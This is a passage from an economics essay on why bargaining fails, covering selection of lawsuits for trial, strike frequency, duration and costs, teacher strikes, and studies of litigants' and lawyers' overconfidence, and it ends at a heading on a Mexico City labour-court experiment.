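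Another example comes from thirteenth-century England, where private individuals brought criminal prosecutions and could settle them until judges began to disregard the settlements and take a jury's verdict anyway. At first the parties did not expect this and settled as usual, so the records contain verdicts for settled disputes. Klerman compared these with the verdicts in cases that had not settled. The share of defendants found guilty was more than twice as high in one group as in the other.

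One study, by Helland, Klerman and Lee, found almost no selection in New York City. It used lawyers' confidential closing statements, which recorded both settlement amounts and trial awards. The average settlement was almost identical to the average trial award multiplied by the plaintiffs' chance of winning, and the two sets of figures had almost the same spread. Klerman and Lee know of no other model or study that implies so little selection, but they consider the general prediction of selection well supported.

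The evidence on the 50% win rate is weaker. Most researchers have only checked whether plaintiffs win half of their trials, and nearly all found that they do not. In Japan, for example, plaintiffs won about 80% of judgments over fatal car accidents. But the model predicts 50% only when both sides have the same amount at stake and their forecasts are almost perfect, so a different figure does not refute it. A better test is whether the win rate moves towards 50% as trials become rarer. Waldfogel found in 1995 that plaintiffs in American federal courts won close to half of their trials in types of cases that rarely went to trial, but nearly all or almost none in types that often went to trial.

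*Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard, 2018) repeated this kind of test on about half a million observations from Taiwan's civil courts. Taiwan is a useful comparison because its system differs so much from the American one. Fewer than 25% of cases settle, far fewer litigants have lawyers, and the two sides cannot demand each other's documents as Americans can. Plaintiffs' win rate again tended towards 50% where trials were rarer. A study of suits against government agencies in China found the same pattern.

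Chang and Hubbard call their evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive. They had to assume that the stakes, the information and the strength of claims did not differ between groups of cases in ways that could produce the pattern. That assumption matters because Jonah Gelbach showed that Priest and Klein's model and its main rivals can all be written as versions of one general model, so any of them can fit almost any set of settlement and win rates if the researcher is free to choose the quantities that can't be observed.

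The prediction about unequal stakes has only weak support. Kessler and colleagues found that plaintiffs won 3.8% less often when defendants had more to lose, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Malpractice plaintiffs also win few trials, as the prediction implies, but that may instead be because doctors know better than their patients whether they made a mistake.

Siegelman and Donohue tested the claim that win rates carry no information. They reasoned that in a recession more people who lose their jobs will sue for discrimination, including people with weak cases, because new work is harder to find. If the claim were right, plaintiffs would still win as often as in good times, but their win rate fell. Klerman and Lee consider this good evidence against the prediction, though it comes from a single study.

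### When one side knows more

The private-information account predicts that trials will be the cases in which the informed side is most confident, such as that of the driver who knows that the car was going 20 mph, rather than the close cases. In the first section's example, only the careful defendants refuse the plaintiff's demand, so plaintiffs win just 20% of the trials.

In that model, which Lucian Bebchuk developed in 1984, defendants go to trial if their defence is strong enough and settle otherwise. Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde instead analysed a model in which the informed side makes the offer. Suppose that a plaintiff knows the strength of the claim. If the defendant accepted every high demand, plaintiffs with weak claims would make high demands too. The defendant therefore refuses high demands more often than low ones, and strong claims reach trial more often than weak ones.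 Both models predict that the better-informed side will win most trials, but not what share it will win. Steven Shavell showed that any win rate is possible, depending on how strong the claims are to begin with.

The malpractice study fits this account at least as well as it fits Priest and Klein's. Doctors usually know more than patients about what happened, and the claims that reached trial were disproportionately ones in which the experts found no error. The Taiwanese results are evidence against this account. If one side's private information were the main cause of trials, win rates should move away from 50% as trials become rarer, and Chang and Hubbard found that they did not. Waldfogel's comparison of American cases at early and late stages, described in the first section, suggests a way to reconcile these findings. Private information may matter most early in a case, before the two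 sides exchange documents.

In most disputes, each side knows something the other does not. Klerman and colleagues give the example of an employee who loses a job and sues for discrimination. The employee knows how the supervisor behaved, the employer knows how the employee's work compared with that of colleagues, and each can find out part of what the other knows. Klerman and colleagues modelled this situation with explicit rules for bargaining, which Priest and Klein had left out. In their model, the cases that went to trial were still usually close ones, but plaintiffs did not always win half of them.

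Suppose the plaintiff makes a single offer that the defendant must accept or refuse. The plaintiff can settle nearly all the claims that would probably lose, and the defendant gives in on those that would almost certainly win. The claims that reach trial are ones the plaintiff is likely, but not certain, to win, so plaintiffs win more than half of trials. If the defendant makes the offer, plaintiffs win less than half. A win rate of 60% might therefore reflect who had the stronger bargaining position much more than the merits of the claims.

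### Trials as a measure of failed bargaining

The trial rate leaves out most of the cases in which the parties did not reach a deal. Among the single-outcome cases that Alexander and colleagues studied, 1,095 ended in trial. Another 29,029 ended because a judge dismissed them on the defendant's motion or granted summary judgment. These were also decided by a court rather than settled, and counting them raises the share of impasses from 0.4% to about 10%. Not all of these impasses were inefficient, because a defendant has little reason to pay anything for a claim that has no legal basis and can be disposed of with a short motion. The "other dismissals", nearly a quarter of the total, could contain more impasses or more hidden settlements.

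Court statistics count a settlement reached after a costly delay the same as any other. George and Yoon found that federal cases that settled took 15 months on average, longer than those that ended in dismissal or judgment before trial. Cases that went to trial took about 28 months, and 30% of trials led to an appeal, prolonging the dispute. George and Yoon suggest that many parties settle only after a judge's rulings have shown them how strong their case is. In support, a 2009 study that Alexander and colleagues cite found that many cases settled shortly after a judge refused to dismiss them or to grant summary judgment.

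Eisenberg and Lanvers found no evidence that the overall settlement rate had changed materially over time, although trials had become much rarer. The trial rate can fall if judges decide more cases from written filings, even if no more cases settle. The fall in trials since 1990 therefore does not show that litigants have become better at bargaining.

Comparisons between countries have a similar problem, because one country can have far more failed settlements than another and waste less on each. Taiwan's low settlement rate may reflect how little its litigants save by settling, rather than poor bargaining. Most Taiwanese lawyers charge a flat fee at the start, typically $1,500 to $2,500 for each court that hears the case, so a client who settles after filing has already paid. The courts are also quick. Half of the ordinary civil cases that end in a judgment do so within 166 days of filing.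 When settling saves little, a small disagreement is enough to prevent it, and the parties lose less by going on to a judgment. In the United States, half of the federal civil cases that reached trial in the year to June 2026 had waited more than 33 months.

A single trial is also poor evidence that either litigant was foolish. In Priest and Klein's model, honest errors in the litigants' estimates can cause a trial, and neither side can correct for them without seeing and trusting the other's estimate. To find out whether real litigants are also overconfident, researchers need the litigants' forecasts, which court records do not contain.

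## When do strikes happen, how long do they last and what do they cost?

Governments have counted strikes for far longer than anyone has counted failed sales or settled lawsuits. In the United States, 30 major work stoppages began in 2025, idling 306,800 workers who together missed about 1.5 million days of work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026). That is more stoppages than the average of 17.8 a year since 2006, but far fewer than the record high of 470 in 1952. The record low was 5, in 2009. The days lost in 2025 average less than five minutes for each of the country's roughly 160 million employees.

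The counts in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *More work stoppages in state and local government than private industry* (2026), and the numbers of workers from the Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* (2026).

| Year | Major stoppages that began | Workers involved |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 39 | 393,700 |
| 2005 | 22 | 99,600 |
| 2009 | 5 | 12,500 |
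| 2015 | 12 | 47,300 |
| 2018 | 20 | 485,200 |
| 2020 | 8 | 27,000 |
| 2023 | 33 | 458,900 |
| 2024 | 31 | 271,500 |
| 2025 | 30 | 306,800 |

A few very large disputes can account for much of the number of workers involved in a year's stoppages. In 2018, when teachers walked out in several states, 20 stoppages involved far more workers than the 31 stoppages of 2024. Participation was higher still in the 1970s, reaching almost 1.8 million workers in 1974.

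The official count includes only stoppages that involve at least 1,000 workers and last at least one shift between Monday and Friday. It left out a four-day strike by 580 ice hockey players in 2025, for example. According to the Economic Policy Institute, 58% of private-sector workers are in firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, and Cornell University's Labor Action Tracker recorded 303 stoppages in 2025, compared with 30 in the official count. The official figures probably miss a smaller share of strikers than of stoppages. If nearly all of the other 273 stoppages fell below the size limit, they involved fewer than 273,000 people, and probably far fewer.

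The Bureau does not separate strikes from lockouts, in which the employer stops the work, but only 5 of Cornell's 303 stoppages were lockouts. It also does not count people at other companies who could not work because a strike cut off their supplies.

Strikes and lockouts in Canada involved fewer workers in 2025 than in 2024, but many more working days were lost. The Maple's *How did labour fare in 2025?* (2026) reports Statistics Canada figures showing that 193 strikes and lockouts from January to October involved 286,628 workers and led to 4.3 million lost working days, the most since 1990. In all of 2024, 468,740 workers missed 2.4 million days. The average per worker therefore rose from about 5 days to about 15. American workers in major stoppages missed about 5 days each in 2025, with government employees averaging 3 and private-sector workers nearly 11.

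### How many contract negotiations lead to a strike?

Counts of strikes don't show how often bargaining fails, because they leave out negotiations that ended without a strike. The number of strikes can also fall just because fewer workers are unionised. *The Effects of Teacher Strikes On Compensation, Working Conditions, and Productivity* (Lyon, Kraft and Steinberg, 2026) cites estimates that the unionised share of American workers has fallen by more than 60% since 1970, and participation in strikes by about 90%. Union members therefore also seem to have become less likely to strike.

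The better measure is strike incidence, the share of contract negotiations that lead to a strike. *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992) covers 5,002 American negotiations from 1970 to 1989, each involving at least 1,000 workers. Only 10% led to a strike and 0.4% to a lockout, but another 47% led to a holdout, in which employees keep working under the terms of the expired contract while talks continue. Earlier studies had almost entirely ignored holdouts, and so had counted these negotiations as successes. With holdouts included, 57% of the negotiations led to a dispute, ranging from 43% in utilities to 73% in transport.

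Other samples give somewhat higher strike rates. McConnell found 13.8% in American contracts, and Gunderson, Kervin and Reid found 16% in Canadian ones.

Settlements clustered around the expiry date, much like the last-minute agreements in laboratory bargaining. Excluding contracts renegotiated early, only 12% settled before the old contract expired. Of those still open, 15% settled on the expiry date, and 24% of the rest settled the next day. Half of all strikes began within two days of expiry. After the first week, about 11% of the remaining disputes ended each week, a rate that stayed roughly constant for the first 100 days.

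| Type of dispute | Median length | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 32 days | 63 days |
| Strike | 27 days | 43 days |
| Strike, with any holdout before it | 53 days | 76 days |
| All disputes | 37 days | 65 days |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of disputes drag on for months.

A holdout costs less than a strike, but it still hurts the firm. Employees may "work to rule", doing only what the old contract requires, which slows production. Customers and suppliers may hesitate to sign deals with a firm that could soon be on strike, and any new working methods under negotiation have to wait. A holdout is therefore an impasse too, and for large American contracts some kind of impasse was more common than a prompt settlement.

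### How a strike could reveal a firm's profits

As the first section described, a firm that cannot afford a high wage may have to endure a strike to convince the union that it can't pay more. A version of Cramton and Tracy's model with simple numbers shows how.

Suppose an hour of labour is worth between $56 and $64 to a firm, with every value in that range equally likely. The firm knows the exact value, but the union knows only the range. The contract will last three years, and neither the firm nor the workers earn anything during a strike. If the union also knew the value, the two sides would split it evenly, so if the value were $58, the wage would be $29 an hour.

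The union's best opening demand in this case is about $30.07. Firms with a figure above $60.14 accept it immediately. Firms with a lower figure refuse, go through a strike and then offer half their figure, which the union accepts. The firm with a figure of $58 makes its offer after 39 days, and a firm with a figure of $56 makes its offer after 75 days.

The union can believe these late offers because a more profitable firm would be worse off if it copied them. The table shows each firm's profit per hour of labour, averaged over the three years and ignoring interest.

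| Value of an hour of labour | Firm pays $30.07 at once | Firm waits 39 days, then pays $29 |
|---|---|---|
| $62 | $31.93 | $31.83 |
| $58 | $27.93 | $27.97 |

The strike takes up 3.6% of the contract. The firm at $62 would lose 3.6% of a $33 profit, or about $1.17 an hour, to save $1.07 in wages. The firm at $58 loses 3.6% of a $29 profit, or about $1.03, to save the same amount, so it gains slightly. The differences are only a few cents because a struggling firm has no reason to wait longer than it takes to make bluffing unprofitable.

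The model predicts that longer strikes end in lower wages, in this example $29 after 39 days and $28 after 75. How quickly the agreed wage falls depends on how much a strike hurts. In a more realistic example, strikers find temporary jobs at non-union pay and the firm keeps going with replacements at about three-quarters of its usual productivity. The agreed wage then falls by about 3% for every 100 days the strike lasts.

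A holdout reveals the same information as a strike, and the model implies that it should last just as long, even though it costs the firm less per day. If a holdout costs a tenth as much per day, the wage also falls a tenth as fast. The cost and benefit of waiting another day therefore shrink in the same proportion, and the firm settles on the same day as it would in a strike. The median strike lasted 27 days and the median holdout 32, which fits this prediction.

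When a contract expires without a new agreement, a union can either strike or hold out, which means its members keep working at the old wage. During a strike, they live on strike pay, savings or temporary work. A strike does more damage and so brings a higher wage in the end, but it is worth the extra cost only if the old wage has become low. Unions should therefore be more likely to strike after inflation has eroded the old wage, or when temporary jobs are easy to find.

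### Do wages fall as strikes get longer?

McConnell (1989), in *Strikes, Wages, and Private Information*, tested the theory's most direct prediction on American contracts and found that the real wage was about 3% lower after a 100-day strike. An earlier working paper by McConnell described the data as about 3,000 contracts from 1970 to 1981. The result agrees with the theory, but the effect is small. For a median strike of 27 days, the drop is less than 1%, or about 25 cents on a $30 wage.

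David Card ran a similar test on Canadian contracts in 1990 and found no sign that wages fell as strikes lengthened. Both studies assumed that no unobserved factor affected both the length of a strike and the wage. But an unusually united union might hold out for longer and also win more, which would hide a real decline in wages. Two later studies, one with Spanish data and one with Canadian, rejected the assumption. Their ordinary regressions, like Card's, showed no significant relationship between strike length and wages.

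In their 2002 survey, Cramton and Tracy argue that the test was never decisive, because private information doesn't always imply falling wages. If the union has the private information, such as how well its members can manage without pay, a long strike shows that they can manage well, and the wage rises. Wages can also rise if a strike is about to become more painful for the firm. Suppose a firm has 30 days of stock in its warehouse and is bargaining over a three-year contract, with interest at 10% a year. Even on the first day of a strike, 97% of the weight in setting the wage falls on what will happen after the stock runs out. The agreed wage can rise with each day of the strike, as that point gets closer.

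This defence protects the theory from Card's result, but it also weakens the support from McConnell's. If the theory is consistent with wages rising, falling or staying level as a strike continues, the finding that they fall slightly is only weak evidence for it.

### Other tests of private information

A better test is whether disputes are more common when the union is less certain about what the firm can afford. Nobody records that uncertainty, so Joseph Tracy used the volatility of the firm's share price as a stand-in, assuming that investors and union negotiators are about equally unsure of the firm's future. In American negotiations from 1973 to 1977, strikes were more common and longer at firms with more volatile shares. An increase in volatility of one standard deviation was associated with strikes 8 days longer, compared with an average of 50 days. The result came from volatility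 specific to the firm and its industry, not from swings in the whole stock market. The theory implies this, since a union can see the state of the economy as well as the firm can.

Cramton and Tracy found this relationship between uncertainty and strikes in American data for 1970–81 but not for 1982–89, and in Japan disputes were less common in industries with more industry-specific uncertainty. One possible reason for the change in the United States is that President Reagan dismissed the striking air traffic controllers in 1981. Unions may then have feared that employers would replace strikers, and that fear may stop a union from striking even when it knows little about the firm.

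The evidence on when unions choose to strike is stronger. In several American and Canadian studies, strikes were more common when inflation had eroded wages under the previous contract. A model in which striking is the union's only option doesn't predict this, because the old wage matters little once work has stopped. The old wage matters if the union can also choose a holdout, in which members keep working at that wage while bargaining continues. Allowing for holdouts also helps to explain how strikes vary over the business cycle. Susan Vroman found that strikes in American manufacturing between 1957 and 1984 were more frequent but shorter when unemployment was low. In good times firms have less reason to resist a wage demand, so disputes are shorter, and strikers can find temporary work more easily, so unions are more willing to strike. However, a study of 6,000 British negotiations in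 the 1980s found more strikes where jobs were scarcer.

Changes in the law provide another test of the theory. Three Canadian provinces have banned firms from hiring replacements during a strike. Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy estimated that strikes were 24 days longer and wages 4.4% higher under the bans. Both results are roughly what the theory predicts, but they are only weakly significant. Their estimate that strike incidence was 12 percentage points higher is very imprecise. A study of manufacturing contracts before 1986 found no effect of Quebec's ban. The model predicts that making a union wait a few weeks before striking will change very little, and such rules did not affect the number or length of strikes. But wages were 4.2% lower where a 10-day wait was compulsory, which the model doesn't explain.

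Kennan and Wilson (1989), in *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data*, compared several versions of the private-information theory with the general findings on strikes in the United States and Canada. In a war of attrition, each side waits for the other to give in. In a screening model, the union starts with a high demand and lowers it until the firm accepts. In a signalling model, such as the example above, the firm delays its own offer to show that its profits are low. Kennan and Wilson looked at what each version predicts about the number of strikes, their average length, the rate at which they settle and the wages that follow. This is a harder test than the wage test, because a theory has to match all of these at once.

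Cramton and Tracy's model fits the data on how often disputes happen and how long they last fairly well, though they did not formally test it. They chose one number, the union's uncertainty about the firm's value, which they set so that the value could be up to 7% above or below the average. The model then produced disputes in 52% of negotiations, compared with 57% in the data. Its disputes lasted 32 days on average, which they compared with 37 days in the data. But the 37 days is a median and the mean was 65, so the model matches the length of disputes less well than their comparison suggests.

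The model also predicts that a given dispute becomes more likely to settle as time passes, but the actual settlement rate was flat. To reproduce the flat rate, Cramton and Tracy had to assume that uncertainty varies widely between firms. The model also implies that at least half of all negotiations lead to a dispute, however small the union's uncertainty, but in some industries fewer do. Adding a small one-off cost of starting a dispute would solve this problem. According to their survey, a cost of only 1% of the amount at stake would halve the predicted number of disputes. But the predicted dispute rate would then depend heavily on a cost that nobody has measured.

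A more basic weakness is the problem with quick offers raised in the first section. In *Bargaining and Strikes*, Hart (1989) showed that long strikes are possible if there is a short delay between offers and the firm's profitability drops after a certain point, as it might when its stock runs out or customers leave. Cramton and Tracy instead assume that one party can delay its reply and the other can't improve its offer in the meantime, and acknowledge criticism of that assumption.

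### Strikes by government employees

Most American strikers now work for state and local governments, which have no profits to hide from a union. In 2025, these governments accounted for 17 of the 30 major stoppages and 76% of the workers involved. This is a recent change, since private industry accounted for 72% of the major stoppages that began between 1993 and 2025.

Lyon and colleagues argue that the usual theory needs changing for schools. A district does not try to maximise profit, and its budget depends on local taxes and on state and federal funding. A strike puts pressure on the district, but it also signals to voters and politicians that teachers consider schools underfunded.

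Private information could still matter, because a published budget doesn't show how much more money a government could raise. In New York City's 1990 pay talks, officials said the city was in serious financial trouble. Barry Feinstein, who led a union of 12,000 municipal workers, replied that earlier administrations had said the same: "On every occasion we were right, and the city was wrong." The city's budget director insisted the estimates were sound.

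Teacher strikes are much shorter than the strikes in the contract data. Lyon and colleagues searched about 90,000 news articles, along with state records, and found 745 strikes between 2007 and 2024. The most common length was one day and the median was two. Lyon told Nash (2026), in *5 Questions with Melissa Arnold Lyon on the Impacts of Teacher Strikes*, that 90% lasted less than ten school days and the longest lasted 35. About 71% took place in states where teacher strikes are illegal.

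A one-day strike seems too short to test how much the employer can bear. Teachers' pay also rose after strikes, whereas in the signalling model strikes go with lower pay, because the employers that hold out are those that can afford least.

### Do strikers gain?

Workers lose wages during a strike and come out ahead only if the new contract makes up for them. The average contract in Cramton and Tracy's data lasted 2.7 years. Workers who strike for 27 days lose 2.7% of the pay they could have earned over those 2.7 years, so the strike has to raise their wage by just under 3% for them to break even. A strike of 43 days, the mean, has to raise it by about 4.6%. Strike pay and temporary work lower these thresholds.

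By this standard, the typical strike of the 1970s paid off well and later ones did not. Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers, whose work Lyon and colleagues summarise, estimated that strikes in the 1970s immediately raised wages by 8%. After the dismissal of the air traffic controllers in 1981, strikes on average brought no real gain.

Teachers are an exception. Lyon and colleagues compared districts before and after their first teacher strike with districts that never had one, giving more weight to comparison districts that resembled the striking ones in enrolment, unemployment, child poverty and social background. Pay in the two groups had moved together for the five years before a strike, which supports the comparison. After a strike, pay and benefits rose by about 3% more in the striking districts at first, and by the fifth year the gain was 6%, or $7,629 per teacher a year in 2018 dollars.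 About half of the gain came from salaries and half from benefits.

The estimate is lower than in the 2024 version of the paper, *The Causes and Consequences of U.S. Teacher Strikes*, which covered 772 strikes and put the gain at 8%. The new figure holds up with different comparison groups, such as only states that never had a teacher strike. But the pay data end with the 2019–20 school year, so the estimate doesn't cover strikes since the pandemic. It could be too low if districts without a strike raised pay to avoid one. It would be too high if unions tended to strike just as more money was becoming available, although pay before the strikes showed no sign of this.

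A short strike costs teachers very little compared with the raises that follow. In 2017–18 the average top salary for a teacher with a master's degree was $66,919, so two unpaid days in a school year of about 180 days would cost that teacher about $740. The estimated rise in salary alone was about $1,300 a year soon after the strike and about $4,000 a year by the fifth year.

Lyon told Nash that teacher strikes of less than two weeks were about as successful at raising pay and spending as longer ones. A teacher strike closes schools at once, and parents have to find childcare or stay at home, so pressure builds faster than it would at a factory with a full warehouse.

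### Who else pays?

Taxpayers paid for the teachers' gains. Revenue and spending per pupil both rose by about 7%. Districts did not cut teaching jobs or enlarge classes, and the number of pupils per teacher fell by half a pupil, or 3.2%.

Pupils missed more than 71 million school days in these strikes, but Lyon and colleagues found little sign of lasting harm to their learning. They can rule out an average fall in maths scores of more than 0.02 standard deviations in the year of the strike and the year after, and can rule out even smaller falls in reading. Strikes of two weeks or more were associated with a fall in maths scores of 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations, which disappeared after the following year. Much longer strikes in Belgium and Argentina did lasting harm. Pupils who missed several months of teaching did worse in later life, and in Argentina the closures led some mothers to leave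 work.

Harm to customers can be harder to notice because it may appear years after the dispute. Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas (2004) studied a Bridgestone/Firestone tyre plant in Decatur, Illinois, where the company demanded concessions in 1994, workers went on strike and the company hired replacements. They compared tyre failures by plant, year and age of tyre, and found that tyres made at Decatur during the dispute failed significantly more often than those made there before or afterwards, or at other plants. Defects were particularly common in early 1994, before the strike began, and around the end of 1995, when replacements and returning strikers worked side by side. Statistics on days lost would not count this harm, because the people who made those tyres were at work.

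Mas (2008) found something similar at Caterpillar, a construction equipment maker that had a series of disputes in the 1990s. Machines from the plants in dispute were resold more often, received worse appraisals and sold for less than comparable machines. Mas estimated that poorer workmanship cost their owners at least $400 million in lost use. Like the tyre study, this one covers a single company, and other disputes may do less damage.

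Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner (2012) studied nurses' strikes in New York State between 1984 and 2004, comparing patients admitted during a strike with patients admitted to the same hospital at other times and with patients at other hospitals. Deaths in hospital were 18.3% higher among those admitted during a strike, and readmissions within 30 days were 5.7% higher. If 3 in 100 patients would normally die, an 18.3% increase would mean about 3.5 in 100. Patients admitted during strikes were no sicker than usual, and outcomes were no better at hospitals that hired replacement nurses. Health care workers were involved in 11 of the 30 major American stoppages in 2025.

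Firms can reduce their own losses from a strike by building up stocks before a contract expires. The big American airlines, which can't stockpile flights, insured each other against strikes between 1958 and 1978. An airline whose staff went on strike received payments from the others, which had gained its passengers. These payments totalled more than $611 million, and they may have prolonged some strikes by reducing the airlines' losses.

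### Is a strike that pays off a bargaining failure?

A teachers' union that gives up two days' pay and wins a 6% pay rise hasn't obviously made a mistake. But the rise moves money from taxpayers to teachers, and the same rise without a strike would have kept the schools open. Under the definition used here, the strike was an inefficient impasse if the union and the district could have agreed on such a deal beforehand.

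Perhaps they could not, because the gains came from new revenue, and a district can't promise money that voters and legislators haven't yet provided. In a separate study, Lyon found that teacher strikes made political candidates far more likely to prioritize education. If only a strike could bring that about, the union and the district could not have reached a 6% deal without one, because other people controlled the money. The Hicks paradox then applies to the politicians, who could have foreseen the strike and provided the money before it happened.

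In the private-information account, a wasteful strike can still be the best that either side can do, because the firm has no less damaging way to prove that it is short of money. Cramton and Tracy's model weakens this argument, because in it a holdout would reveal the firm's position just as quickly and with smaller losses. The union strikes because it expects a higher wage, so the extra damage wins its members a larger share and reveals nothing more about the firm. Both sides would be better off if the union accepted a holdout and the firm made up the difference in pay.

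Strikes since 1981, which brought no real gain on average, are harder to defend from the union's side. Some may have prevented pay cuts, and others may have been meant to keep the threat of a strike believable in later negotiations, as Hicks suggested. The average may also combine successful strikes with disastrous ones. Even a strike that leaves the union better off and the firm no worse off may be a failure once we count the harm to patients and customers, who had no part in the bargaining.

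## Do litigants go to trial because they are overconfident?

If overconfidence sends people to court, many of those who refuse an offer should do worse at trial than if they had accepted. Courts rarely record refused offers, but a California publication has long printed them alongside verdicts, based on reports from the lawyers. Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, used these reports to study 2,054 cases from 2002 to 2005 in which settlement talks failed and a jury, judge or arbitrator decided the outcome.

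They compared each award with the defendant's last offer and the plaintiff's last demand. They counted it as an error by the plaintiff if the award was no higher than the offer, and as an error by the defendant if the award was no lower than the demand. In only 14.5% of cases, the award fell between the two, meaning neither side had erred. Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud, and separately Jeffrey Rachlinski, had found much the same in older cases from the same publication.

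| Study and period | Cases | Plaintiffs who erred | Defendants who erred | Average cost of a plaintiff's error | Average cost of a defendant's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and Syverud, 1985–86 | 529 | 61% | 25% | – | – |
| Gross and Syverud, 1990–91 | 359 | 65% | 26% | – | – |
| Rachlinski, 1981–88 | 656 | 56% | 23% | $27,687 | $354,900 |
| Kiser and colleagues, 2002–05 | 2,054 | 61% | 24% | $43,100 | $1,140,000 |

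Plaintiffs erred more often, but defendants' errors cost far more. In samples taken every five years, the share of cases without an error fell from 27% in 1964 to 14% in 2004, even though California made it easier during that period for each side to obtain the other's evidence. A lawyer's experience, law school and firm size did not help predict errors.

### Why a bad result does not prove bias

A litigant who judges the odds correctly can still do worse at trial than by settling. Suppose a plaintiff has a 25% chance of winning $300,000 and refuses $50,000. The award is worth $75,000 on average, so refusing is sensible if a trial costs the plaintiff less than $25,000. But three out of four such plaintiffs will win nothing and, judged against the offer they refused, will count as having erred by $50,000. If defendants in these cases refused to settle for $150,000, one in four will have to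 pay $300,000 and will count as having erred by $150,000. We should therefore expect frequent small errors by plaintiffs and rare large ones by defendants when most awards are zero and a few are large.

Averages are a better guide than counts of errors. Across all the cases that Kiser and colleagues studied, the last offer averaged about $112,000, the award $536,000 and the last demand $667,000. Before legal costs, the average plaintiff gained by refusing the offer, and the average defendant gained by refusing the demand. But a settlement somewhere in the wide gap between their positions might have been better for both than trial.

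The definition of an error also inflates the plaintiffs' error rate. A plaintiff who refuses an offer of nothing and wins nothing counts as making an error, even though there was no money to accept. In medical malpractice cases, plaintiffs lost 80.5% of the time and erred 80.8% of the time, and those who erred had turned down only $14,600 on average.

Another problem is that the records leave out everyone who settled. California law lets either side make a formal offer, and a party who refuses one and does worse at trial may have to pay some of the other side's costs. When only the defendant had made a formal offer, 83% of plaintiffs erred, compared with 61% when neither side had. Kiser and colleagues suggest that the penalty may encourage gambling. But it may have persuaded cautious plaintiffs to settle, leaving the stubborn ones to go to trial. Defendants may also be more likely to make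 formal offers when their case is strong.

### Gains, losses and risk

Rachlinski explained the results with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present situation, and tend to avoid risk over gains but seek it over losses. Guthrie (2003), in *Prospect Theory, Risk Preference, and the Law*, gives the example that most people prefer a certain $1,000 to a 50% chance of $2,000, but would rather face a 50% chance of a $2,000 fine than pay $1,000 for certain.

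A plaintiff usually chooses between a certain gain and a gamble, and a defendant between a certain loss and a gamble. In the lawsuit from the first section, if both sides put the plaintiff's chances at 50% and neither minds risk, the settlement range runs from $40,000 to $60,000. A plaintiff who dislikes risk might accept $30,000, while a defendant who would rather gamble might pay no more than $50,000. These attitudes to risk would explain why defendants offer so little, and why plaintiffs who go to trial receive so much more on average than the offers they refused.

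It doesn't fully explain why talks fail, because in this example the settlement range moves down by $10,000 without narrowing. The range shrinks if defendants' taste for risk is stronger than plaintiffs' dislike of it, and it could also shrink if plaintiffs see themselves as recovering a loss. An injured worker who thinks of full compensation as the starting point may treat any smaller offer as a loss, and gamble on a trial to avoid it.

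Attitudes to risk tend to reverse when the chances are small. Guthrie notes that people usually prefer a 5% chance of $1,000 to a certain $50, and would rather pay $50 than face a 5% chance of a $1,000 fine. A plaintiff with a very weak claim may therefore hold out for more than the claim is worth on average, and the defendant may be willing to pay that much.

We can't tell from trial results whether a defendant was overconfident or knowingly gambled unless we know what the defendant expected. The two causes can also act together. Keith Hylton's 2023 model of litigation, which Research Features summarises, combines mutual optimism with prospect theory.

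### How accurate are lawyers' forecasts?

In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked American lawyers about a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum result they would count as a win and estimated the chance of doing at least that well. The researchers later learned the outcomes of 481 of the cases. Only 31% had gone to trial and 59% had settled, so the sample includes cases that were successfully negotiated as well as ones that were not.

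| Lawyer's side | Lawyers | Average forecast | Met the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 182 | 65% | 52% |
| Civil defendant | 155 | 65% | 63% |
| Criminal prosecution | 79 | 73% | 67% |
| Criminal defence | 65 | 50% | 44% |
| All | 481 | 64% | 57% |

Lawyers overestimated their chances of meeting their goals by about 7 percentage points on average. Civil plaintiffs' lawyers were overconfident by 13.5 points and civil defendants' lawyers by 2.5, which adds up to 16 points. In the first section's lawsuit, opponents could disagree by up to 20 points and still settle. Overconfidence of this size would not usually prevent a settlement by itself, but it would leave only about 4 points for any other disagreement. The comparison is rough because opposing lawyers can both meet their goals. If one wants at least $50,000 and the other wants to pay no more than $80,000, an award of $60,000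 satisfies both.

The most confident lawyers made the largest errors. Those who put their chances at 86–100% met their goals only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or lower were too pessimistic. They expected to succeed 27% of the time and succeeded 48% of the time. Some of this pattern would appear even without bias, because random error in forecasts tends to make the highest ones too high and the lowest too low. The average gap of 7 points between forecasts and outcomes is better evidence of overconfidence.

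Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as the rest, and asking lawyers to list reasons why they might fail did not lower their forecasts. Part of the reason may be that some lawyers misremember their goals and count failures as successes, which gives them little reason to lower their next forecast. When the cases were over, 66% said they had met their minimum goal, but only 57% had. Of the 208 who had fallen short, two-thirds were pleased with the result.

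Overconfidence may also come from how lawyers prepare. Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, found that lawyers judged an outcome more probable when it was described in more detail. A lawyer who has spent months building a client's case can probably picture winning in more detail than losing.

These forecasts can't show that representing one side causes the bias. As Spamann (2024) notes, lawyers choose which side to work for, so people who already think injured patients usually deserve to win may be more likely to become patients' lawyers. Experiments that assign roles at random avoid this problem.

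### Optimism or private information?

Other studies fit bargaining models to records of real disputes to see whether optimism or private information explains them better. Waldfogel's 1998 comparison of win rates favoured optimism. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* (Colzani and Santos-Pinto, 2021) cites two later studies that also support optimism. Amy Farmer and colleagues (2004) found that optimism fitted the results of salary arbitration in Major League Baseball better than models in which only one side has private information. Antonio Merlo and Xun Tang (2019) link failure to settle with mutual optimism.

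This is weaker evidence for overconfidence than it may seem, because honest errors can also make both sides optimistic. A model in which both sides have private information might fit the evidence as well as one based on optimism.

### An experiment in Mexico City's labour court

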